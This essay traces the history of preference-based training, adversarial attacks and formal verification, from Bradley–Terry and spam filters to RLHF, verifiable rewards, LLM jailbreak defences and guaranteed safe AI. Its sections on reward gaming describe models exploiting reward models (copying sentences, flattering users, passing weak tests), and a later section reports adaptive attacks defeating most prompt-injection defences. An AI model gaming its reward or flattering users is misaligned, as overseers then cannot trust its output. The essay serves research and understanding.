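A second alternative replaces the reward model with automatic checks of code and mathematical answers. Lambert and his co-workers named this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in their 2024 work on Tülu 3, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained it on about a million examples of good answers, a million preference pairs and only 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used the method on a larger scale for its R1 model. Reinforcement learning for R1 took 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5% of the total, because pretraining had taken 2.8 million hours. R1's final stage combined checkable rewards with reward models trained on preferences.

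By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models, each with extensive reinforcement learning in its own field, and then training one final model to reproduce their skills. Lambert reports that Kimi K3 used nine specialists and that DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published their full training methods for ChatGPT and Claude, so these open models are the best available guide to current practice.

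Training with checkable rewards relies heavily on policy gradients but does not use Bradley and Terry's formula. As this kind of training spreads, the older research on reinforcement learning is becoming more important, while preference measurement is increasingly limited to qualities that no program can check, such as tone.

### Where the components came from

| Component | Source | Who paid for the source | Grade of descent | What companies added |
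|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula for preferences | Bradley and Terry, 1952 | Probably the US Department of Agriculture | Same formula | A neural network that can score new answers |
| Learning from compared behaviour | Akrour, 2012; Wilson, 2012 | European Union and French research agency for Akrour; unconfirmed for Wilson | Named predecessor | Short clips, larger tasks, paid contractors |
| Policy gradient | Williams, 1992; Sutton, 1999 | NSF for Williams; AT&T employed Sutton | Same formula | A pretrained language model as the policy |
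| Limit on each update | Schulman and colleagues, 2015 | Office of Naval Research, DARPA, Army Research Office | Same algorithm in 2017; named predecessor of PPO | Clipping |
| Penalty for drift | *Sequence Tutor*, after Todorov | Unconfirmed | Same formula | Use with human preferences on GPT-2 |
| Direct preference optimization | Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | Office of Naval Research, Stanford | Same formula as Bradley–Terry | Use in larger released models |
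| Inverse reinforcement learning | Russell, 1998; Ng and Russell, 2000 | Unconfirmed | Resemblance | Nothing traceable |

The table leaves out the most expensive parts, which had no close equivalent in the earlier research. OpenAI trained GPT-2 and GPT-3, and without a fluent starting model, few answers would have been worth comparing. Companies also built an industry around collecting judgements. Scale AI, which supplied Ziegler's labelers, had a small trusted group answer some questions first, then mixed those questions into freelancers' work and removed people who did badly on them. Lambert estimates that a serious budget for preference data ran from $100,000 to $1 million after ChatGPT's release, so most academic groups could not afford RLHF.

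### One score for people who disagree

A reward model gives each answer a single score, which hides disagreement just as the combined totals did in the pork tasting. Reinforcement learning makes this worse. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. The gap between the reward model's scores is ln 1.5, or 0.41, which accurately reflects the split. But if the starting model gives both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the best policy under the penalised objective gives A 98% of the time and B only 2%.

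People often disagree about which text is best. When Ziegler and colleagues had several people choose the best of four texts, two labelers agreed 38% of the time on positive continuations and 46% on summaries, compared with 25% expected by chance. Even two of the researchers, who knew exactly what they were looking for, agreed only about 61% of the time. Much of this disagreement reflects close calls between similar texts, but people may also weigh a summary's accuracy against its coverage differently.

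Lambert and colleagues trace the difficulty to assumptions carried over from control theory. An engineer's reward function gives the same value whenever the same situation occurs, while people's preferences change over time and with the setting. They also note that training a model to each user's preferences raises the question of which values a developer should agree to build in. Ziegler and colleagues propose the more modest remedy of asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary instead of ranking it. People who disagree about which of two flaws is worse may still agree that both exist.

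Inconsistent answers can impair training even when people share one scale. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) tested two leading algorithms on simulated teachers with different weaknesses. Both algorithms often did poorly when the teacher gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, and also when it made random errors exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. A correct model of human error is therefore not enough to protect training from it. In a difficult walking task, letting the teacher skip pairs or call them equal worked better than forcing a correct choice every time.

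### Gaming the reward model

A reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have judged, but training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, even if it is unlike anything they judged. Christiano and colleagues saw this problem when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, a simple tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. They corrected this by collecting new comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed.

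Collecting new comparisons does not help if the people making them reward the wrong thing. Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 human choices to train GPT-2 to summarise. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but the model was mostly copying. It took whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news, and labelers preferred a crude program that copied the first three sentences to the trained model.

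The instructions had told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and the researchers found 55 of 60 summaries from the model accurate, compared with 27 of 60 from a model trained on human-written examples. Labelers may also have checked for copying because it was quick. The reward model had learned to predict their choices well, so the training would have looked successful in a test using the same labelers.

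A programming error in the same project showed how much a model's behavior depends on the reward. The error reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty for drift, so the model stayed fluent while training pushed it toward the lowest score. Labelers had been told to give low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

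Lambert considers some gaming of the reward inevitable. The drift penalty limits it by keeping the model's output close to text that people have judged, but a stronger penalty leaves the model less room to improve. In mathematics and programming, checkable rewards avoid the reward model's errors, though a model can still exploit a weak check, such as tests that miss some bugs.

### Flattery and other shared biases

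Chatbots come to flatter their users in much the same way as copying arises. The formula uses only which answer a person picked, not the reason. If people tend to pick answers that agree with them, agreement raises the score, and the policy learns to agree whether or not the user is right. More comparisons from the same people would make the reward model more certain without correcting this bias. A bias towards long answers is a similar problem, which Lambert lists among the known difficulties of RLHF.

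Replacing people with an AI judge does not automatically remove such biases. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges about as often as the humans agreed with one another, but it favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than the humans did. When asked only which summary was better, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to PPO's 47% of the time, compared with 58% for people. When the prompt also asked it to consider which summary was more concise, GPT-4's figure rose to 54%. A written instruction can therefore correct part of a bias that developers have already noticed, which gives some support to judging answers against written principles. The researchers found this bias only because they had human judgements to compare with GPT-4's.

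## 2004 to 2026: Making learned systems withstand deliberate attack

Reinforcement learning pushes a language model towards answers that its reward model overrates. People attacking a learned system search for its mistakes in a similar way, and spammers were doing so long before RLHF existed. Their contest with email filters started a line of research that matters for alignment, because a chatbot that behaves well with ordinary users may still misbehave when someone deliberately tries to make it do so.

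### Spam filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a spammer and a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. The classifier gave each word a number based on how much more often it appeared in spam than in legitimate email. It blocked a message if the numbers for its words added up to more than a threshold.

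A spammer can lower the total by adding or replacing words, but every change costs the spammer some sales, and a heavily altered message sells nothing. The spammer's best reply is the cheapest set of changes that gets the email through, if it costs less than the spammer gains. If the total is 3 points above the threshold and each added word lowers it by 0.5, six words are enough. The filter's designer can also calculate this reply and build a filter that checks whether a harmless-looking email is what a spammer would have produced by altering spam.

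Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 481 spam emails and 2,412 legitimate ones. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam emails without an attack, and all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words. The filter built to anticipate the attack missed 93. However, the test assumed that the spammer and the defender knew each other's incentives and methods. When the game continued for many rounds, it never reached a stable state. The filter learned to treat the words spammers added as suspicious, so spammers stopped using them, and the filter then learned to treat them as harmless again.

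Real spammers don't have a copy of the filter. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) assumed only that a spammer could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked. The spammer needs to find just one message that passes with few changes, which doesn't require working out the whole filter. For filters that add up word scores, Lowd and Meek proved that a manageable number of tests always finds a message needing at most twice as many changes as the best one. In experiments on filters trained with 500,000 Hotmail messages, more than half of the successful searches came within 17% of the best. The searches could still take many tests, with a median of 261,000 in one setting.

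### Attacks that follow the gradient

At the time, some researchers hoped that more complicated classifiers would be safer. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on one such classifier, a detector of malicious PDF files, worked for only 0.025% of the files. Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli, at the University of Cagliari in Italy, suspected that the attack was too weak. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), they recall realising that an attacker could use the gradient of the classifier's score to find which changes would lower the score fastest.

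Biggio, Corona and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, published this attack later in 2013 in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. They tested it on PDF files and allowed the attacker only to add content, because removing content could break the file. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get past a simple classifier. An attacker who had never seen the real classifier did nearly as well by practising on an imitation trained with 100 files.

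Neural networks only seemed much harder to fool. Their scores were almost flat over large regions, so the gradient there was close to zero and the attack stopped after making little progress. The attack succeeded far more often when Biggio and colleagues also steered it towards files that resembled legitimate ones. Designers of image classifiers later mistook the same effect of near-zero gradients for security.

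### Tiny changes to images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, described a similar attack, which they found while trying to understand what neural networks learn. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's answer. According to Biggio and Roli, the researchers expected visible changes to the background or to the object itself. The changes were almost invisible, yet the network classified a series of altered photographs as ostriches. The researchers called such inputs adversarial examples.

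Random noise did far less harm than adversarial changes. A network still classified about half of a set of handwritten digits correctly when noise made them hardly readable to people, while much smaller adversarial changes reduced its accuracy to zero. Some of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so the weakness was not limited to one trained network.

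Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simple explanation. Suppose a classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every input by ε, always in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by

ε × m × n

where *m* is the average size of a weight and *n* is the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and changes of 0.1, the score shifts by 1.0. If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel out and the typical shift would be only about 0.03. An image with 100,000 inputs and weights of the same size would need changes of just 0.001 to shift the score by 1.0.

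Designers make neural networks behave almost like simple sums over short distances because that makes them easier to train. Altering images by a single step along the gradient therefore fooled one digit-reading network 89.4% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained a network of the same kind on both altered and ordinary images, and its error rate on altered images was only 17.9%. It was still highly confident in its wrong answers.

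### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label and θ stands for the network's weights. L is the loss, which is high when the network gets the image wrong. The attacker picks the change δ, from a set S of permitted changes, that makes the loss highest. The developer picks the weights that make the average worst-case loss lowest.

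Mądry and colleagues traced the formula to the statistician Abraham Wald and to robust optimization, a branch of mathematics that looks for decisions that hold up under the worst conditions allowed. In a 1945 paper, 72 years before Mądry's, Wald studied decision rules that minimise the maximum risk. If one rule loses 1 in good conditions and 10 in bad, and another always loses 3, this criterion selects the second. This is the strongest grade of descent, because the formula has the same structure and Mądry and colleagues named its source. Their link to spam research is weaker. Biggio and Roli observe that Dalvi's method of preparing for simulated attacks is not very different from adversarial training, but this resemblance doesn't show that one came from the other.

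For a simple sum, the developer can calculate the attacker's worst change exactly. In the earlier example, that change always moves the score 1.0 points toward the wrong answer, so the classifier has to be right by more than 1.0 points. For a neural network, Mądry and colleagues approximated the worst change by taking several small steps along the gradient and returning to the permitted set whenever a step left it. They then updated the weights as if the altered image were an ordinary training example. Better attacks might still have existed, but when they started the search from 100,000 random points around an image, the resulting losses were all similar.

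On handwritten digits, their network was right 98.8% of the time on unaltered images and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy fell from 87.3% to 45.8% when an attack could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 255. The protection also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs, since the same kind of network reached 95.2% with ordinary training. Training took longer too, because seven attack steps for every update meant computing about eight gradients instead of one. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach".

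### Defences that hid the weakness

Many other defences appeared at about the same time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine that a leading conference had accepted that year. Seven made the gradient useless to an attacker, for example by adding randomness or a step with no gradient, but did not remove the underlying errors. Attacks adapted to each design defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. Mądry's defence was one of the two that did not hide the gradient, and its accuracy under attack was 47%, close to the original figure.

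They also listed warning signs that an evaluation has failed. An attack with no limit on how much it can change an image should always succeed, since it could replace the image altogether. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty. An attacker who knows everything about a network should do at least as well as one who knows nothing, and many small steps should work at least as well as one large step. Because a single successful attack is enough to refute a designer's claim that none can succeed, designers had to attack their own defences as an informed opponent would.

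### A guarantee from random noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, offered a way out of this cycle of defence and attack. Their method makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each one, and returns the answer that the network gives most often. Let p_A be the probability of that answer, p_B the probability of the runner-up and σ the strength of the noise. No change smaller than

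R = (σ/2) × [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

can alter the result. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹ is Thurstone's conversion of percentages to standard deviations, so 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. If σ is 0.5 and the two probabilities are 90% and 10%, R is 0.64.

The proof is for the worst network that could have produced these probabilities. Moving the image by a distance *d* moves all its noisy copies by the same distance. With two possible answers, the most damaging network has a flat boundary between them, at right angles to the movement, and the probability of the original answer falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). This stays above 50% as long as *d* is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is 0.64 again. The argument doesn't depend on how the network works, so it applies to networks far too large for exact proofs. But the probabilities are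 estimated from samples, so the guarantee has a small, adjustable chance of being wrong.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for 49% of images against changes of size less than 0.5, and for 12% against changes of size up to 3. A change of size 1 could alter one pixel completely or 1,000 pixels by 8 on the 255-point scale. Later that year, *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) combined smoothing with adversarial training and raised the share guaranteed at 0.5 from 49% to 56%.

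Progress on CIFAR-10 has also been slow. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% accuracy under attack, compared with Mądry's 46% seven years earlier, while the best accuracy on unaltered images was close to 100%. They predicted that larger networks and more data would raise accuracy under attack to about 90% at most. People would probably do no better, because some of the permitted changes make an image no longer look like the object it is labelled as.

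### Whether small changes were the right threat

A spammer wants an email to get through and still sell something, and doesn't care whether it looks almost identical to an earlier version. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made this point in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, and argued that most papers on defences studied abstract games unrelated to any specific security problem. Ian Goodfellow, who had helped to start the research on images, was a co-author. Biggio and Roli likewise call it a misconception that adversarial examples should involve the smallest possible changes. They argue that tiny changes are useful for measuring how sensitive a network is, but that a real attacker would make whatever changes the situation allowed and aim for a confident mistake.

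This is a serious criticism of the benchmarks. An improvement from 46% to 74% against one narrowly defined kind of change is little evidence of how a system will handle a road sign with stickers on it, and even less of how a chatbot will respond to an attack. The best reply is that the research also taught people how to test a defence. A designer must assume an informed attacker who adapts, and this rule applies to changes of any size and to inputs other than images.

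### What carried over to language models

Research on language models supports that reply. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences meant to stop attackers from making a model ignore its rules or follow instructions hidden in a document. Most of the designers had reported that attacks almost never worked, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Nicholas Carlini had also worked on the 2018 study of image defences, and he brought the same standard to language models. The result also shows that many designers had not yet adopted that standard.

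Researchers adapted adversarial training to language models. In *HarmBench* (2024), Mazeika, Phan and colleagues trained a language model to refuse harmful requests while an automatic attack kept updating a pool of difficult prompts. The model became considerably more resistant to a range of attacks. Szegedy and colleagues had used a similar, constantly replaced pool of images in 2013. By 2026 people were also supplying difficult cases, including workers Anthropic engages to try to make Claude fail.

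The set S is much harder to define for text. A limit on each pixel gives the attacker's half of Mądry's formula a clear meaning, but someone talking to a chatbot can rewrite the whole request, change the subject or continue over many messages. Guarantees like Cohen's therefore do not cover most attacks on language models, and developers rely on testing.

They also surround the model with trained filters, which check what users send and what the model answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version. The researchers wrote down which content was permitted and forbidden, had language models generate examples of both, and trained the filters on them. In automated tests, the filters reduced the share of successful attacks from 86% to 4.4%. They increased the computation needed to run the model by about 24% and led it to refuse an extra 0.38%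 of ordinary requests. Dalvi and colleagues had faced the same trade-off with spam filters, and counted losing a legitimate email as 10 to 1,000 times worse than letting spam through. It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic's researchers drew on the spam work, so this too can only be called a resemblance.

### Who paid for the work

| Work | Funding other than from companies | Company involvement |
|---|---|---|
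| Dalvi and colleagues, 2004 | Sloan Fellowship (private) | None listed |
| Lowd and Meek, 2005 | NSF fellowship | Microsoft employed Meek and hosted part of the work |
| Biggio and colleagues, 2013 | Region of Sardinia, Humboldt Foundation | None listed |
| Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | Unconfirmed | Google or Facebook employed four of the seven authors |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | Unconfirmed | Google employed all three authors |
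| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | NSF, Sloan Fellowship | Google fellowships |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | Unconfirmed | None listed |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Unconfirmed | Bosch employed Kolter alongside Carnegie Mellon |

Direct public funding is confirmed for three of the eight works, and companies contributed to five. Wald's funding is unconfirmed. The table probably understates the public share, because state universities employed Dalvi's group, Biggio's group and two of the three researchers on Athalye's paper. Companies played a larger role here than in the early theory of reinforcement learning, especially between 2013 and 2014, when Google researchers helped turn a problem known mainly to security specialists into a central topic in machine learning. A group with money from Sardinia and a group based partly at Google made the discovery independently in the same year, so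 it did not depend on any one funder.

In 2019, DARPA announced the largest public programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). As an example of such deception, DARPA (2019) described altered stop signs that a self-driving car's software read as 45 mph speed limits. Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019) quotes the agency's view that the field "now appears increasingly pessimistic" because defences were proving harder to develop than attacks. Much of the money went to companies. Intel was the prime contractor for one team, in a four-year, multimillion-dollar project with the Georgia Institute of Technology. DARPA's web page for the programme, *GARD*, also lists IBM and Google Research among the participants.

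The main ideas, which are the game, the min-max formula and randomized smoothing, were all in print by the time GARD was getting started. GARD set out to find a theory of why learned systems are vulnerable and to build defences against broad classes of attack. Its clearest products are testing tools. The web page criticises existing evaluations for "simplistic measures that may not be relevant to security", and the programme built a public testbed called Armory that tries defences in realistic scenarios. Armory uses a software library called the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. According to DARPA (2021), the library began outside the programme and GARD then developed it further. Google Research contributed deliberately flawed defences on which researchers can practise their attacks. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports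 that DARPA handed technology from GARD to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2024. It is unconfirmed whether any developer of language models has used these tools to train or test a chatbot.

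## 1967 to 2026: Proving that programs and neural networks meet a specification

A model that withstands every known attack may still fail against one that nobody has tried. Ordinary software has the same problem, because a test covers only the inputs that somebody ran. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification for every permitted input. Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare worked out the basic method in the late 1960s.

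### Floyd and Hoare's method

Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, attached a claim to each arrow of a program's flowchart, such as "n is positive". If every step that starts from a true claim leads to another true claim, all the claims hold however long the program runs. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, adapted this to programs written as text and called his treatment "essentially due to Floyd". He wrote

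P {Q} R

to mean that if P, the precondition, is true before program Q runs, then R is true when Q finishes.

His example divides a whole number *x* by another, *y*, by subtracting *y* again and again. The remainder is *r* and the number of subtractions is *q*:

```
r := x
q := 0
while r ≥ y:
    r := r − y;  q := q + 1
```

The symbol := means "set to". If *x* is 17 and *y* is 5, *r* falls from 17 to 12, 7 and 2, while *q* rises from 0 to 3. The precondition is that neither *x* nor *y* is negative. The specification requires that x = r + y × q and that *r* is smaller than *y* when the program ends.

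The loop is the hard part, because it can repeat any number of times. Hoare dealt with it by finding an invariant, a statement that every pass through the loop leaves true. Here the invariant is x = r + y × q. It is true before the loop, when *r* equals *x* and *q* is zero. Each pass then changes the right-hand side to

(r − y) + y × (q + 1) = r + y × q

so the total stays the same. The loop stops only when *r* is smaller than *y*, which is the other half of the specification. These few lines cover every pair of numbers.

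However, if *y* is zero, subtracting it never makes *r* smaller and the program runs forever. Hoare's proof is still valid because it describes only what is true if the program finishes. Floyd's method for proving that a program finishes was to find a quantity that falls at every step and cannot fall indefinitely. Here *r* is such a quantity if the precondition also requires *y* to be at least 1.

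A proof also depends on the specification being right. Suppose the programmer forgot to require that *r* be smaller than *y*. The program could then stop after its first two lines, which set *r* to *x* and *q* to zero. Those values satisfy the equation, so the proof would be correct even though the program never divides anything.

ARPA, as DARPA was then called, supported Floyd's paper. Floyd suggested that a programmer could label the loops and leave the rest of the proof to a computer. ARPA and NASA later paid for work at Stanford on automating such proofs. *Automatic Program Verification I* (Igarashi, London and Luckham, 1973) describes this work. Hoare worked at the Queen's University of Belfast, and it is unconfirmed whether he had a grant.

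### Model checking

Writing proofs by hand was tedious, and even a short program could need a long proof. In 1981 Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France, independently proposed a method that replaces the proof with a search. *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009) explains that an engineer describes a system as a finite set of states with possible steps between them. The specification uses temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. A railway's specification might require that two trains are never on the same stretch of track, and that a waiting train eventually gets through.

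To check the first requirement, a computer can start with the set of states in which two trains share a track. It then repeatedly adds every state that could lead in a single step to one already in the set, until there are none left to add. If the railway's starting state is not in the set, two trains can never share a track. If it is, the computer can print a counterexample, which is a sequence of steps that leads from the starting state to two trains sharing a track. Clarke and colleagues report that some people use model checkers only to get these counterexamples.

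The number of states grows very quickly as a system gains components. Ten components with ten states each can have ten billion combinations. In 1987 Kenneth McMillan, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, realised that a compact formula could stand for a huge set of states. This let researchers check systems with more than 10^20 states, and later refinements raised the figure above 10^120.

NSF supported Clarke and Emerson's 1981 work. NSF and the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry consortium, sponsored later research on the compact formulas. The method was useful to chip makers because it is fairly easy to describe a circuit exactly as a finite set of states. Software was harder, but in 2002 Microsoft researchers built a model checker for the code that connects Windows to devices such as printers. The National Academy of Engineering's *Memorial Tributes* (2022) credits the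 model checker with greatly reducing Windows crashes.

### Satisfiability solvers

Many model checkers now pass the search to a satisfiability (SAT) solver. This program takes a list of conditions on true-or-false variables and looks for values that meet all of them. Suppose the conditions are:

- A or B
- not A, or C
- not B, or C
- not A, or not C

If the solver tries setting A to true, the second condition requires C to be true and the fourth requires C to be false. The solver therefore backtracks and sets A to false. The first condition then requires B to be true, the third requires C to be true, and all four conditions hold.

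To look for a bug, an engineer writes conditions that are met only if a system starts normally, follows its own rules for a certain number of steps and then breaks its specification. Any solution describes a bug, and if there is no solution, the system has no bug of that length. Clarke and colleagues cite a circuit that produced 12 million conditions on 4 million variables. A solver took 69 seconds to find a bug 37 steps long.

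This speed came from improvements around 2000. According to *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, the solvers GRASP and Chaff led these improvements. When they reached a contradiction, they identified the earlier guesses that caused it and added a condition that ruled out the same mistake elsewhere in the search. On problems from model checking, this approach was up to a hundred times faster than any other.

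The basic procedure of guessing and backtracking is much older. In 1958 the logicians Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam wanted to spend the summer on Hilbert's tenth problem, a famous question about equations, but they did not think anyone would pay for it. They instead proposed a study of theorem proving to the US National Security Agency (NSA). Davis (2007), in *SAT*, recalls that the agency agreed on condition that they work only on satisfiability and leave its name out of their report. The Air Force paid for the following summer, when they worked on Hilbert's problem. They then hastily put together a paper from the earlier work. Its acknowledgement thanks the Air Force but not the NSA, which had paid for the original idea and chosen its subject.

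### Proof assistants and the seL4 kernel

SAT solvers work without human help but handle only questions of a limited form. A proof assistant can handle almost any mathematical statement, although until recently a person had to supply the main steps. Its central safeguard comes from LCF, a system that Robin Milner developed in the 1970s. Only a small piece of code, the kernel, can mark a statement as proved, and it accepts only basic logical steps. The University of Cambridge's *Publications on LCF and HOL* explains that other parts of the program can search for a proof by any method but must turn the result into steps that the kernel can check. A mistake in the search may therefore waste time, but it cannot lead the kernel to accept a false statement.

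The UK's Science Research Council funded the Edinburgh version of LCF, the first with this design. In *50 years of proof assistants*, Paulson (2025) objects to accounts that credit advances in computing to industrial research alone and overlook universities and government funding.

The best-known program verified with a proof assistant is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can do. Researchers at NICTA, an Australian institute funded mainly by government, completed the proof in 2009. They wrote an abstract description of the kernel and proved that the code does only what the description allows. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) puts the original kernel at 10,000 lines of code and the proof at 200,000. The proofs have since grown to more than a million lines, as researchers proved security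 properties and extended the guarantee to the binary code the machine runs.

Gerwin Klein and his co-authors reported in 2009 that the proof had taken about 20 person-years, 9 for general tools and 11 for seL4 itself. Designing and writing the kernel had taken about 2 person-years. The 11 person-years work out to roughly 900 lines of code verified per person per year. Klein's group expected a second kernel of the same kind to need only about 6 person-years, but even that was far too much work for most software.

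The results were good enough to attract users for whom a software failure could be disastrous. DARPA put seL4 in a small drone, which then resisted attacks by a team of hackers. Inria, a French state laboratory, released a verified compiler called CompCert in 2005. When other researchers tested compilers with random programs, they found hundreds of bugs in the standard ones and only a handful in CompCert, all in a part that Inria had not verified. Companies have since adopted the method. In 2024 Amazon began using a verified program to decide who may access its cloud services, and the program makes more than a billion of these decisions a second.

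### Verifying a neural network

Floyd and Hoare's method relies on a programmer who knows what each part of the program is for. Training, rather than a programmer, sets a neural network's weights, and nobody can write a meaningful claim beside each one. A verifier therefore has to treat the whole network as a large formula and check whether any permitted input gives a forbidden output.

Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that leave a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Fixing which units have positive inputs reduces the network to simple sums, which linear programming can handle. But 300 units have 2^300, or about 10^90, possible combinations of positive and negative inputs.

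In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and their co-authors found a way to avoid trying most combinations of positive and negative cases for a network's ReLU units. Their program extends the simplex method, which George Dantzig devised for linear programming in 1947 while working for the US Air Force. It starts by ignoring the ReLU rule, looks for a forbidden result, and then repairs the units that break the rule. It splits a unit into its positive and negative cases only when repairs keep failing. An SMT solver, which is a SAT solver that can also do arithmetic, handles the splitting and so links Reluplex to Davis and Putnam's work.

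The researchers tested Reluplex on a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. The system had 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 weights. Each network took in five numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and scored five pieces of advice, such as "strong left". Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within a certain range of distances and speeds. It also found inputs that made networks violate other requirements, and some checks ran out of time. The source of the work's funding is unconfirmed.

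### Bound propagation

Later verifiers are faster because they calculate limits on each unit's output, layer by layer. A network with two ReLUs shows how this works and where it goes wrong:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

If *x* can be anything from −1 to 1, so can −*x*, and each ReLU gives a number between 0 and 1. Adding the upper limits gives a maximum output of 2. The true maximum is 1, because *x* and −*x* cannot both be positive, but the calculation treats the two units as unrelated. A verifier using these limits could not prove that the output always stays below 1.5, although it does.

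One remedy is to split the range at zero. The second ReLU gives zero when *x* is between 0 and 1, and the first gives zero when *x* is between −1 and 0. In both cases the sum is at most 1, which is the true maximum. But each split can double the work, so only a tiny fraction of the possible splits are practical for a large network.

Another remedy is to keep track of *x* in the limits. For an input *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never exceeds (z + 1)/2. The sum is therefore at most

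(x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The two *x* terms cancel, and the verifier gets the right answer without splitting anything. Terms rarely cancel this neatly in a real network, so leading tools use limits of this kind first and then split the cases that remain undecided. One such tool, α,β-CROWN, won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2024.

The 2022 competition included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, roughly 10,000 times as many as one of the aircraft networks. But the tools typically had to determine only whether slight changes to one photograph could alter its label, and in some cases only a few pixels could change. The size of network the tools could handle in the 2026 competition is unconfirmed. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights, almost 5,000 times as many as VGG-16. Randomised smoothing scales better, but its guarantee is statistical and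 also covers only small changes to an input.

Besides the problem of size, it is hard to specify what to prove. The aircraft engineers could describe a dangerous approach with five numbers, but no one has a comparable description of a dishonest answer.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues nevertheless proposed building AI safety on formal verification in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their co-authors included Stuart Russell, Clark Barrett of Reluplex and Christian Szegedy, who had helped to discover adversarial examples. The proposal has three parts:

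- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For an insulin pump, the world model would predict a patient's blood sugar after each dose, and the specification might require blood sugar to stay within a safe range with 99.99% probability. The verifier would have to prove that the controller achieves this. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model leaves out the effect of exercise, the pump could endanger a patient who goes running, even if the proof is correct.

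The main objection is that nobody can specify harm in the open world. A pump has one number to keep within limits, but a general assistant can do harm through bad advice, through code it writes or through what it leads someone to believe. Harmfulness is no easier to write down as a rule than helpfulness. *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025), a newsletter on the subject, distinguishes two difficulties: finding out what people want a system to do, and dealing with real-world details that the specification omits, such as an attacker who learns a secret by timing an otherwise correct computation.

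Dalrymple and his co-authors reply that a specification need not capture everything people value. It could cover a limited task or rule out a few catastrophic outcomes, and it could err on the side of caution. The world model could include several competing theories and represent uncertainty explicitly. AI systems could help write the specification and the world model, and people could then inspect them, which they cannot do with the assumptions hidden in a trained network.

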